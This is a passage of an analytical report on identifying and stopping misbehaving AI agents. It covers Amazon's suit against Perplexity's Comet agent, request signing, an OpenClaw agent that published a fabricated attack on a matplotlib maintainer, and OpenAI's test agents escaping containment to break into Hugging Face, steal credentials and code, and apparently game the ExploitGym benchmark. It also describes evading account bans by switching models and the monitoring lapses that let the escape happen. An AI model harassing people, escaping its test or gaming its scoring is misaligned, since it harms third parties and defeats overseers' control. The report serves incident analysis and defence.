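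Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended suit. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. That claim would presumably avoid the problem that defeated the injunction, because it involves people, rather than a tool, entering Amazon's store for Perplexity.

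Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that the court has since cut some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The type of device could matter a great deal, because the appeal ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's, and that reasoning may not apply if the assistant works differently on a phone. In early December 2026 no injunction was in force, and no court had decided whether Perplexity must keep its agent out of Amazon's store.

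### From user-agent strings to signed requests

Amazon sued partly because it wanted Comet to label its traffic. The simplest label is the user-agent string, a header where an agent can give its name so that a website can allow, slow or block it. But like any header, it is easy to fake, and an agent can copy the string that Chrome sends.

Some companies also publish the network addresses their automated visitors connect from, so that a site can check whether a visitor's address matches the name it gives. This works for an agent on the company's own servers, but not for one like Comet running on a laptop, because its requests come from the same home or office connection as the user's ordinary browsing.

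A digital signature is much harder to fake. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force published RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, a standard way to sign the requests that browsers and other programs send to websites. In 2025 it set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to agree on how automated visitors should use such signatures. In the group's early drafts, the agent's maker signs requests with a private key that it keeps secret. It also publishes a linked public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to create them.

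Suppose a company sells a shopping agent that runs on the company's own servers, and a customer sends the agent to an online shop. The company has already put its public key in a file at a fixed place on its website. Before the agent requests the shop's page, the company's software signs a short description of the request, including the shop's domain name, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. The software then adds the signature to the request's headers, along with a list of what it has signed and the web address of the company's key file.

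The shop, or a security service that filters its traffic, reads the request's headers and fetches the public key from the company's website. It checks that the signature matches, that the request names this shop and that the signature has not expired. An impostor who copies the company's name still cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. Anyone who intercepts a signed request could send it again to the same shop, so signatures should expire quickly. The drafts also allow a random number in each request, which helps the shop spot repeats.

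If the checks succeed, the shop knows which company's key signed the request. It still has to decide whether to let the agent in, because a valid signature doesn't show that the agent will behave well. A related draft describes a file in which the company can give its name, its agent's purpose and a contact address. The shop's security team could find that address in seconds instead of guessing which lab to call, but it may be another abuse mailbox that nobody reads at night.

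The signature also leaves out much of what the company needs to find the agent. It identifies the company that signed but not the customer who gave the instructions, and a company may have thousands of agents running at once. If the agent uses another firm's model, the signature does not have to name that firm. The shop would still have to supply the times and text needed to identify the agent.

Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific label in *IDs for AI Systems*. Each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, would have an identifier, and anyone who deals with that instance could get information about it. The proposal was meant partly to help people who may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. An affected organisation could quote the identifier in its report, and the provider could look up the session without searching the text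 of its logs.

The two ideas would work well together, since a provider could sign the identifier to prevent forgery. An identifier that stayed the same across sites would let websites track the person behind the agent, so it would be safer to use a new one for each session or website and leave the customer's name with the provider. The provider would also have to record which identifier belonged to which session, or it could not trace the identifier back to the customer.

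### Who signs, and who has no reason to

Several large companies adopted signed requests in 2025. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web from OpenAI's servers. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, started recognising signed agents in August, and its first group included ChatGPT agent and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block. Visa announced a shopping-agent protocol that uses the same kind of signature. Amazon's own cloud business added signing to a browser it offers for agents and signature checks to its web firewall.

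Even so, Meta launched a consumer agent, Muse, in September 2026 that, by Amazon's account, did not identify itself at all. This suggests that the obstacle to identification is more commercial than technical. A maker will sign its agent's requests if websites give the agent easier access in return, but it will prefer the agent to look like any other visitor if it expects websites to use the signature to block the agent, as Perplexity had reason to expect of Amazon.

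Signing is also easier for a company that runs its agent on its own servers, where it can keep the private key, than for one whose browser runs on millions of laptops. Those copies cannot safely share one key, because somebody would extract it and sign whatever they liked. The maker would have to sign each request on its servers or give every copy its own key.

A website cannot treat all unsigned traffic as hostile, because people's ordinary browsers do not sign their requests. It could require every agent to sign, but it would still have to detect agents disguised as people. Amazon detected Muse, and for a time Comet, but a smaller site may not be able to do the same.

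Request signing can therefore help when a customer misuses an agent whose maker has adopted it. If a customer uses such an agent to flood a library's catalogue with searches, the library can identify the maker and ask it to stop the agent. But a criminal who downloads a harness can remove the signing code, and one who runs an open-weight model on his own machine has no provider to sign for him. An internal agent that escapes from a lab's test, like the one that reached Hugging Face in July 2026, would sign its requests only if the lab had built signing into the test and the agent kept using the signed route.

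## The matplotlib case of February 2026: an agent run on several providers' models

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. He did not know who was running the agent, where it was running or which model it used, so he had nobody to write to, whereas Amazon knew which company to contact about Comet. About six days later the operator came forward anonymously and said that the agent had used models from several companies. Each company could have closed an account, but probably no company could have stopped the agent on its own. The operator could have stopped it in seconds, and GitHub, the code-hosting site where the agent did almost all its visible work, could have locked it out.

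### A rejected contribution

Matplotlib is a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers review every proposed change. They had received so many poor proposals made with AI tools that they began to require a person who understood the change to take responsibility for it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, Shambaugh describes closing a proposal from an account called MJ Rathbun, whose website identified it as an AI agent. In his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, he adds that he had set the task aside to help beginners join the project, and had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken.

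The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as facts. It then linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion, writing "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent later published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects.

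Shambaugh used the account's public activity record to work out when the agent had been running. His third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. A person could have steered the agent for part of that time, but is very unlikely to have done so for all of it.

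A shutdown prompted by Shambaugh's report could not have prevented the attack, because the agent had published it before he had anything to report. A lab that acted within a day could have kept the agent away from other projects for much of the remaining 51 hours, but the post would still have been online. By Shambaugh's estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

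### The operator's account

Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, reports the operator's public account. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), separate from the operator's personal files. The operator told it to check GitHub on a schedule, manage its own reminders and blog about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

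The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent passed on complaints about the post, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by posting a unique key through one of its accounts. The operator published a statement on the agent's blog, which is good evidence of access to the blog but not of what happened on the virtual machine. Shambaugh has no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, and he warns that the operator may have made up the settings file that came with the statement.

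He gives odds on three explanations:

- He puts 75 percent on the agent having written and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. The 59 hours of activity support this, as does the speed at which long posts appeared. The settings file told the agent to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", which may have been enough to produce the attack.
- He puts 20 percent on the operator having ordered the attack or approved it. The operator could send the agent messages throughout, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward.
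- He puts 5 percent on a person having written the post while pretending to be an agent. A study from Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

These estimates come from one man, who was the target of the attack. Willison thought the attack looked like something such an agent might do on its own, but noted that an operator could easily prompt it to do the same. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* was more sceptical of the idea of a rogue agent.

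The explanation affects which ways of stopping the activity would work. A careless operator might agree to switch the agent off when asked, but one who ordered the attack would have no reason to. If a person was pretending to be an agent, closing a model account would achieve little, because that person could keep writing by hand. Suspending the GitHub account would work in all three cases.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. By the time he published his fourth post, the agent's account had become inactive. He does not say who was responsible, but one of the agent's last posts was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests the operator had decided to switch it off.

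This request was possible only because the operator had chosen to make contact. Shambaugh told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he would otherwise have needed a court order to GitHub, which might have produced an email address, and a second order to Google, which might have led from that address to a person. Experts cited in daily.dev's *Online harassment is entering its AI era* say there is no adequate technical or legal system for tracing agents to their owners.

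### Why the agent can outlast its model

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source harness that became popular soon after its release in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to run on the user's own computer, where it can act without waiting for a request. The user chooses which model it calls.

OpenClaw stores much of what distinguishes one agent from another in ordinary text files. *Agents Unleashed* lists the main ones, which hold information about the user, the agent's identity, the tools it can use, its rules of behaviour (in SOUL.md) and a schedule for connecting to other applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so an agent's rules can change while nobody is monitoring it.

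At a scheduled time, the harness sends a model the instructions from the files, together with any new material such as a comment on GitHub. The harness can save a note about the result and include it in a later request, so the model needs no memory of its own.

If a lab closes the operator's account, the agent's files stay on the operator's machine. The harness can send them to another company's model, which can pick up the work with the same name, instructions and notes. The new model may write differently or refuse something the old one accepted, but a maintainer on GitHub would still see MJ Rathbun, using the same account.

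In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that such agents have "no central actor" able to switch them off. He said OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and X, which might have ways to stop such behaviour, do not run them. Instead, the agents combine commercial and open models with free software that people have already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

He is right that no company can switch off every OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw's developers can release a safer version, but they cannot shut down the copies people have downloaded or make operators install the new one. OpenClaw's creator has since joined OpenAI, according to 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, but that did not give OpenAI control over those copies either.

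A lab has some control over any agent that uses its commercial model. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* describes such agents as running on consumer hardware "independently of AI companies". This is true of the harness, but an agent that calls Claude needs Anthropic's servers for every step Claude takes.

Shambaugh's posts do not mention a report to any lab or a response from one. He would have had trouble choosing a lab because he did not know which model was involved and had to ask the operator. But the attack was public and written by a model, so a lab could have matched his report to a session unusually easily by searching its logs for one distinctive sentence. Sending that sentence to several labs would have been reasonable, since it was very unlikely to match an innocent customer's session.

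It is less clear that a lab would have closed the account. Shambaugh believed that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked through their websites, which suggests that the labs would disapprove of it. But he told Weiss in March that he did not think the post was libellous. An abuse team would have had to judge an insulting article about a public decision, written by an agent that had since apologised. It might well have sent the operator a warning instead. When the agent had reported complaints, the operator had only told it to be more professional.

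### Three hosted models and one at home

The operator said switching between providers meant no single company saw everything the agent was doing. To see how this affects a shutdown request, suppose an agent does 100 jobs a day on GitHub, such as reading a discussion, testing code or writing a reply. Its harness splits these equally among hosted models from companies A, B and C and an open-weight model on the operator's own machine, so each model gets 25.

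One day, four of those jobs make up an attack on a maintainer. Company A's model summarises the maintainer's past work, a task that looks like ordinary research. Company B's model drafts the hostile post, so B has the best evidence. The open-weight model prepares the post for publication, and no outside company has a record of that step. Company C's model answers the complaints, so C has a record of an argument that had already started.

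Each company may see more than its own quarter of the work, because the harness sends saved notes with its requests. If B receives the research notes with the request for a draft, it can see both steps. MJ Rathbun's operator did not say how often the agent changed models or how much of its history each one received, so the claim that no company had the full picture is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

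Suppose the maintainer reports the post and B closes the operator's account. The agent loses 25 jobs a day if the harness drops the failed requests, but may lose none if the harness sends them to another model. After three bans, only the open-weight model is left. It runs on the operator's computer, which the table assumes can handle at most 40 jobs a day.

| Accounts closed | Jobs a day if failed requests are dropped | Jobs a day if other models take them over | Companies that still see new requests |
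|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | A, B and C |
| B | 75 | 100 | A and C |
| A and B | 50 | 100 | C |
| A, B and C | 25 | 40 | None |

Even when other models take over the failed requests, three bans cut the agent's work by 60 percent. The loss could be greater in practice, because a model small enough to run on a home computer may fail at jobs that the hosted models could do. This reduction would be a real improvement for a maintainer facing a stream of proposals and insults, but it would not shut the agent down.

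Getting all three bans is also much harder than getting one. If each lab had a 70 percent chance of finding the account and agreeing to close it, and their decisions were independent, all three would do so only about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Each ban removes a source of evidence. Once C has closed its account, no company can see what the agent does next, so the labs should save their records before closing the accounts.

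The remaining controls do not depend on the choice of model. The operator can end the harness's process, which stops all 100 jobs. If the virtual machine is on a rented server, the hosting company can stop the harness and the open-weight model together, but if it is on a computer at home, the operator is the only host. GitHub can suspend the agent's account, which in this example also blocks all 100 jobs, though the harness would keep running and could be used on another site.

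### How much a ban can still do

The 12 Grams of Carbon article argues that there is no obvious point of control over OpenClaw, because everything runs locally and nobody can report the user to a company such as Google. Yet it proposes controls on the large model providers, including reporting requirements and know-your-customer rules, which would oblige providers to check who their customers are. It also asks whether providers should be allowed to serve other people's software at all.

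Many OpenClaw agents probably depend on a hosted model, so the proposal makes more sense than the claim that everything is local. *Agents Unleashed* gives two defaults, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and says that OpenClaw also supports models from Google, OpenAI and others. Claude Opus runs only on servers that Anthropic or its resellers control. Llama can run at home in principle, but few home computers have enough memory to spare. Its 70 billion parameters need about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and about 35 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each.

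In February 2026 Willison quoted a newspaper report that people were running OpenClaw on the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The version with the most memory has 16 gigabytes, so an agent on a Raspberry Pi must either use a model small enough to fit or call a larger one on somebody else's servers. Most people who want a capable assistant will presumably use a hosted model. Even if that model is open-weight, the company hosting it can close their account.

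A ban would therefore stop many hobbyists' agents, at least until the operator opened another account or chose another model. It would work particularly well if the operator had set up one model and stopped paying attention. But default settings are only weak evidence of which models people use, since being able to change the model is one of OpenClaw's attractions.

Labs can also restrict a harness rather than an account. Users of the OpenClaw harness complained during 2026 that Anthropic had more or less banned it from Claude. Such a restriction can stop agents that nobody has reported, and the lab does not have to identify which agents caused harm. But it also affects people who use their agents for harmless tasks, such as adjusting the heating, and an operator who wants to continue can move the harness to another provider.

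MJ Rathbun's operator could survive a ban more easily than most because they had already set the agent up with several providers. So could the CyberCartel attackers, who changed models as soon as one refused a step. Account bans are therefore useful against ordinary, careless operators but much less so against anyone who has prepared an alternative.

Know-your-customer rules could help even when a ban does not stop the agent. An operator with accounts at three labs may have given each of them a name or payment details, so any one of the labs might be able to identify the operator. The rules would not cover a model that the operator had downloaded. A lab would still need a good reason to give a customer's name to a stranger, but it could contact the customer itself.

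Open-weight models will probably become a bigger obstacle to shutting down agents as more capable ones fit on ordinary computers. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* treats AI systems outside any institution's control as inevitable, and anticipates that some readers will dismiss this as hype from American labs that want to shut down open-weight AI. Their suspicion is understandable, because those labs would benefit from rules against freely downloadable models. The matplotlib case does not settle that argument, because a person had set up MJ Rathbun, held its accounts and could have ended the experiment at any time.

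### GitHub's control over the account

GitHub was better placed than any lab to stop the agent. According to Shambaugh's fourth post, the agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its code proposals, its comments and its blog, which ran on GitHub's web-hosting service. GitHub could have stopped all three by suspending one account, without knowing which model the agent used. It could also have seen the network address the agent connected from, which might have led to the machine's host.

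Matplotlib's maintainers had less power. They could close the agent's proposals and keep it out of their own project, but they could not remove it from other projects or take down its blog. An affected organisation that works on somebody else's platform may have to ask the platform's operator for help before it contacts an AI lab.

Shambaugh contacted GitHub but asked it not to delete the account because he wanted to preserve the public record. He had already used that record to establish the 59 hours of activity, and he published the data for others to examine. Deleting the account would have removed the attack, but also the best evidence about the agent. GitHub could instead have blocked new activity and kept the old posts, perhaps with a warning on the attack or with copies stored out of public view.

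Open Source For You's *GitHub Machine Accounts In Spotlight After AI Agent Shames Project Maintainer* reports that GitHub had begun publicly discussing the large volume of poor AI contributions. Neither the article nor Shambaugh reports any action against MJ Rathbun's account.

Some onlookers tried to stop the agent themselves. Two commenters on Shambaugh's third post said people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. This could work only while the agent was using Claude, so an agent that switched models might get past it. The phrase may also have interrupted Shambaugh's own research. Chatbots he asked to look into his case often stopped partway. He blamed their safety filters, but the commenters thought Claude had come across the phrase.

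GitHub could suspend an account for harassment without proving whether a person or an agent was behind it. A rule against unsupervised agents is harder to enforce. Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky, because MJ Rathbun identified itself as an agent and did not write like a person. He expected the difference in writing to become less obvious.

The main weakness of blocking an account is that the operator can register another. Shambaugh also worries about one person running a hundred agents, each gathering information about a different target. GitHub would have to find and suspend a hundred accounts, which might have nothing visible in common. But the agents might all reach their model through a single account at one lab. If GitHub could get the lab to ban that account, this would interrupt all hundred agents, at least until the operator connected them to another model.

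## Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026: an attack with no known sender

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being run by OpenAI itself, in an internal test of how well its models could attack software, so there was no customer account to ban. OpenAI did not know that the agents had got out, and Hugging Face could see the intruders but not tell whose they were. The two companies were in contact within about a day of Hugging Face making the attack public, but they did not realise that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

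The agents used login details they had found exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands there, collect credentials and copy four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks they were being tested on, because they had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

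### The contact day by day

The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 and Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July. Times are in UTC.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 | Agents break in and spread through several internal systems | The test keeps running, and nobody connects it with Hugging Face |
| Thursday 16 | Publishes its disclosure, with the model still unknown | Has no sign yet that its own agents are involved |
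| Friday 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| Sunday 19 | No recorded contact | Receives an alert about its own systems at 12:03 and begins stopping the test at 17:37 |
| Monday 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Reports the Hugging Face credentials it has found, and learns that the two investigations overlap |
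| Tuesday 21 | No longer has an unknown attacker | Discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face's disclosure described the attacker's methods in general terms but included no network addresses, machine names or account names, so other companies had very little to search for. By then Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

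On 17 July, OpenAI sent Hugging Face an ordinary customer enquiry about the break-in. Neither company has published the exchange, so outsiders can't tell who took part or whether anyone mentioned technical evidence. It was still the first recorded conversation in which the companies could have discovered the connection between the break-in and the test. But the staff who ask a supplier about a data breach are probably not the staff who run experimental models, and nobody at OpenAI had a reason to compare Hugging Face's evidence with the test records.

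The alert on 19 July came from unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were attacking in further runs of the test. It did not come from Hugging Face's disclosure or from anything the agents had done there, and OpenAI says it had no indication at that point of a link with Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to notice them.

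OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server that supplied software packages. Staff took the server offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

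OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An employee who spoke anonymously to Booth said that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform, but by default did not monitor the separate system used for tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates, with hindsight, that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

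### Where the dates differ

Published accounts give different start dates for the attack. Fortune (2026) dates it from 9 to 13 July, using Hugging Face's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions. According to an extract skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, these ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days of that period.

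The two sets of dates are compatible because Hugging Face's longer period includes the agents' preparations, while OpenAI's shorter one starts when the agents got in. But the 16 July disclosure mentioned only "a weekend", and Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the duration. A lab that had searched its logs for that weekend alone would have missed two days of preparation, so an affected organisation should tell a lab when its dates are provisional.

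The sources also differ by a day on when OpenAI first made contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. Both dates come from OpenAI, because Willison compiled his timeline from a talk the company gave at Black Hat, a security conference. A time zone could explain the difference, since a message sent from California on the evening of the 16th would be dated the 17th in UTC. Either way, OpenAI made contact before it knew about its own role.

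### How the two investigations met

OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers through stolen credentials. After the alert of 19 July, its staff found that agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which the technical report calls Organization 1. The staff preserved the files and found credentials for Hugging Face among them. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials and disable the old ones.

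Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. (Willison writes more simply that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.) Hugging Face added that the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package server and the same account at Organization 1 had appeared in both companies' investigations.

Each of these matches would have been weak evidence by itself. The agents had found some of the Hugging Face credentials in public places, where anybody could have found them, and thieves can share the credentials they steal. A hostname shows that a machine was involved, but an outside attacker could have taken over OpenAI's server and used it to attack others. The account at Organization 1 belonged to somebody else, whose login details had leaked online.

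Together they were much stronger, because an outsider would have had to use the same stolen credentials, the same server and the same storage account in the same few days. OpenAI could then check its records of the test, which showed its own agents carrying out the attack. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. According to Breached.company, the four accounts of the incident, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the outside reviewers and the maker of the package server's software, agree on the forensic evidence.

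Hugging Face had records of the attack's effects, and OpenAI had records of its source. The two companies compared a few specific items and identified the sender the same day, without needing to recognise a model's writing style or search customers' prompts.

Evidence can also point to the wrong party. Some of the agents' activity passed through an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and named after CyberGym, a public set of security tasks. Dubach reports that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account to say that an unknown third party had set up and named the application. The maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test either, and Modal said that its platform had not been compromised. If Hugging Face had complained to the organisations named in its logs, it might have spent the first hours questioning people who knew nothing about the attack.

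### The hostname

OpenAI's technical report does not give the date when Hugging Face first had the hostname. Hugging Face must have had it by 20 July, when it mentioned the hostname, but could have had it several days earlier. The disclosure of 16 July already covers nearly as many recorded events as the final timeline, so Hugging Face probably had most of the evidence, possibly including the hostname, before OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July.

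Hugging Face had the hostname but may not have recognised it as OpenAI's. OpenAI has not published the name. If it ended in one of the company's public web domains, anyone at Hugging Face who noticed it could have identified the owner in seconds. A private name that only worked inside OpenAI's network might have looked like a random string. Hugging Face was also sorting through thousands of events, some of them decoys, and a machine name that appeared a few times would have been easy to miss.

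Even if OpenAI's name had been clearly attached to the attack, Hugging Face could reasonably have taken OpenAI for another victim, since attackers often work through other people's computers. That would still have been a good reason to call. Hugging Face could have asked, "Is this your machine, and do you know what it is doing?" without accusing OpenAI of anything or knowing which model was involved. The question would have led OpenAI to the package server, which its staff had already rebuilt once that month because agents had taken it over.

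So the hostname could have led to a call, and the conversation on 17 July was an obvious chance to mention it. If the companies had compared evidence then, they might have found the match three days sooner. The attack on Hugging Face had already ended, but OpenAI would have had a reason to stop its test before the agents broke further into its systems on 19 July.

### What ended the attack

OpenAI's shutdown did not end the attack on Hugging Face. The last action Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, a little over six days before OpenAI began stopping the test.

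The attack most likely ended when it did because of Hugging Face's own defences. But neither company has published the exact time of each step in the clean-up, so outsiders cannot tell which step, if any, coincided with the agents' last action. Some of the agents may have stopped because their runs ended. The evidence is stronger that Hugging Face's work kept the agents out afterwards, since OpenAI continued the test for most of another week without a second recorded break-in.

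OpenAI's shutdown mattered for the organisations the agents might have reached next, and for OpenAI itself. It took place in stages:

- On 19 July staff began stopping the active ExploitGym runs, about five and a half hours after the alert.
- In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. Later that day they blocked the test from running at all and cut most of the research environment's connections to the outside.
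- By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down. They also locked away the models' weights, the parameters a model needs to run.
- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to get output) for the main model, and did the same for models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which staff had found still receiving a little traffic.

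Stopping the test cut off all the agents in it, whichever model they used. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the company could stop the test without interrupting customers. But the main research model existed in several versions and places and could still run in other experiments, so OpenAI had to find those as well.

All the workloads were reported down on 23 July, and OpenAI does not explain what it still had to stop on 25 July. The checkpoint found on 29 July shows, at least, that the earlier report was incomplete. When a lab tells an affected organisation that it has shut an agent down, the organisation should ask what the lab has stopped (a run, a test or a model) and how it has searched for other copies.

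OpenAI was right to block the whole test, because closing one session would have left hundreds of others with access to the same shared credentials and advice. *Brief independent investigation* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had arranged for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to review the agents' behaviour. Both groups worked on site and took no payment, according to Breached.company.

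METR also concluded that the agents seemed to focus more on how the test's scoring program worked than on stealing the answers. This differs slightly from the two companies' emphasis on cheating by finding solutions, and Dubach notes that Hugging Face softened its own wording about answer keys on 30 July. METR's review covered the agents' behaviour, so information about the dates of contact and the stages of the shutdown still comes mainly from the two companies.

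OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. The system pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts, and they can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

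If OpenAI meets these targets, they would be a large improvement on July. But the escalation plan in the technical report covers alerts from automated monitors and employees, and does not mention calls from outside organisations. OpenAI also plans to make clear which staff can pause an experiment and who coordinates notices to affected parties, which suggests that responsibility was uncertain before. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models choosing unacceptable ways to solve hard tasks. An outside caller could have reached a security team that had never heard of the experiment, or a research team that did not handle break-ins.

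### A call on 12 July

If Hugging Face had called OpenAI at noon UTC on Sunday 12 July, it would have done so about 20 hours after the agents first ran a command on its servers. By then they had gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's systems but had not yet copied its source code.

A direct line to every lab would have helped on Sunday only if someone at Hugging Face knew there was an attack to report. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday at the earliest. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which implies that the old ones did not.

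If Hugging Face had known, it would then have had to identify the right lab, which was the condition it was least likely to meet. Four days later, with far more evidence, it still did not know which model was involved. The agents' interest in security tests might have suggested that somebody was running one, but any lab or university group could have been. The hostname was the best clue, if Hugging Face already had it and recognised it. Otherwise it would have had to ask several labs the same question.

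Hugging Face would have found it easier to reach OpenAI than most organisations would. OpenAI was its customer, so the two companies presumably had each other's contact details, and OpenAI reached Hugging Face without difficulty on 17 and 20 July. The public channels would have been too slow, since a vulnerability report sent on Sunday 12 July might not have received a reply until Wednesday 15 July, two days after the attack ended.

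OpenAI had staff available at weekends. On both Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July, they investigated an internal alert and took systems offline or stopped tests. Hugging Face could have prompted the same response by calling those staff, but not by messaging a general mailbox or an account manager who was away until Monday.

Next, OpenAI would have had to match the report to a workload. This looks manageable if the report included the hostname, because the responders knew the package server, and on 27 June their colleagues had traced suspicious activity there to an ExploitGym test. Without the hostname, Hugging Face's best evidence would have been the credentials, which it could have shared safely after revoking them. A long random string is also easy to search for. OpenAI later made the match from credentials it found in stored files, but on 12 July its staff did not yet know about the account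 where the agents kept them.

The last condition is that OpenAI could and would have stopped the agents. It could have, because it ran the test on its own systems. Whether it would have is less certain, because on 27 June its on-call staff had seen agents misbehaving in the same test and let them continue. News that the agents were inside another company would probably have persuaded it to stop them, since OpenAI blocked the test on the day it learned of the connection. It also had little to lose from a false alarm, which would have delayed an experiment rather than shut down a customer's business, as a mistaken account ban can.

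On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. As a rough estimate, if they had worked at the same speed after a call at noon on 12 July, they would have begun stopping it at about 17:34 that day.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did, by OpenAI's timeline | Could the call have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | No |
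| 12 July, 16:18 | Collected database credentials and dozens of keys for other services | No |
| 12 July, 17:28 | Copied a private dataset of 731 megabytes into OpenAI's environment | No, by a few minutes |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Joined Hugging Face's internal network and listed its code repositories | Probably |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Copied source code | Probably |

The call might therefore have saved the source code, but not the credentials or the dataset. This estimate is rough. OpenAI would have needed time to check an outsider's claim, and it did not fully block new runs of the test until 20 July, so some agents could have continued for several hours. But OpenAI might have acted faster on a report of a live attack on another company than on an ambiguous alert about internal systems.

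Hugging Face would have needed to clean its systems even after OpenAI stopped the agents. They had installed a program on its servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds, and stopping the agents would not have removed it. Starting its own containment work at noon on Sunday would probably have protected Hugging Face sooner than the call.

### Blocked forensic requests

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which meant sending them large numbers of the attacker's real commands and malicious files. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from somebody preparing one.

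Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. Agents running on it listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys.

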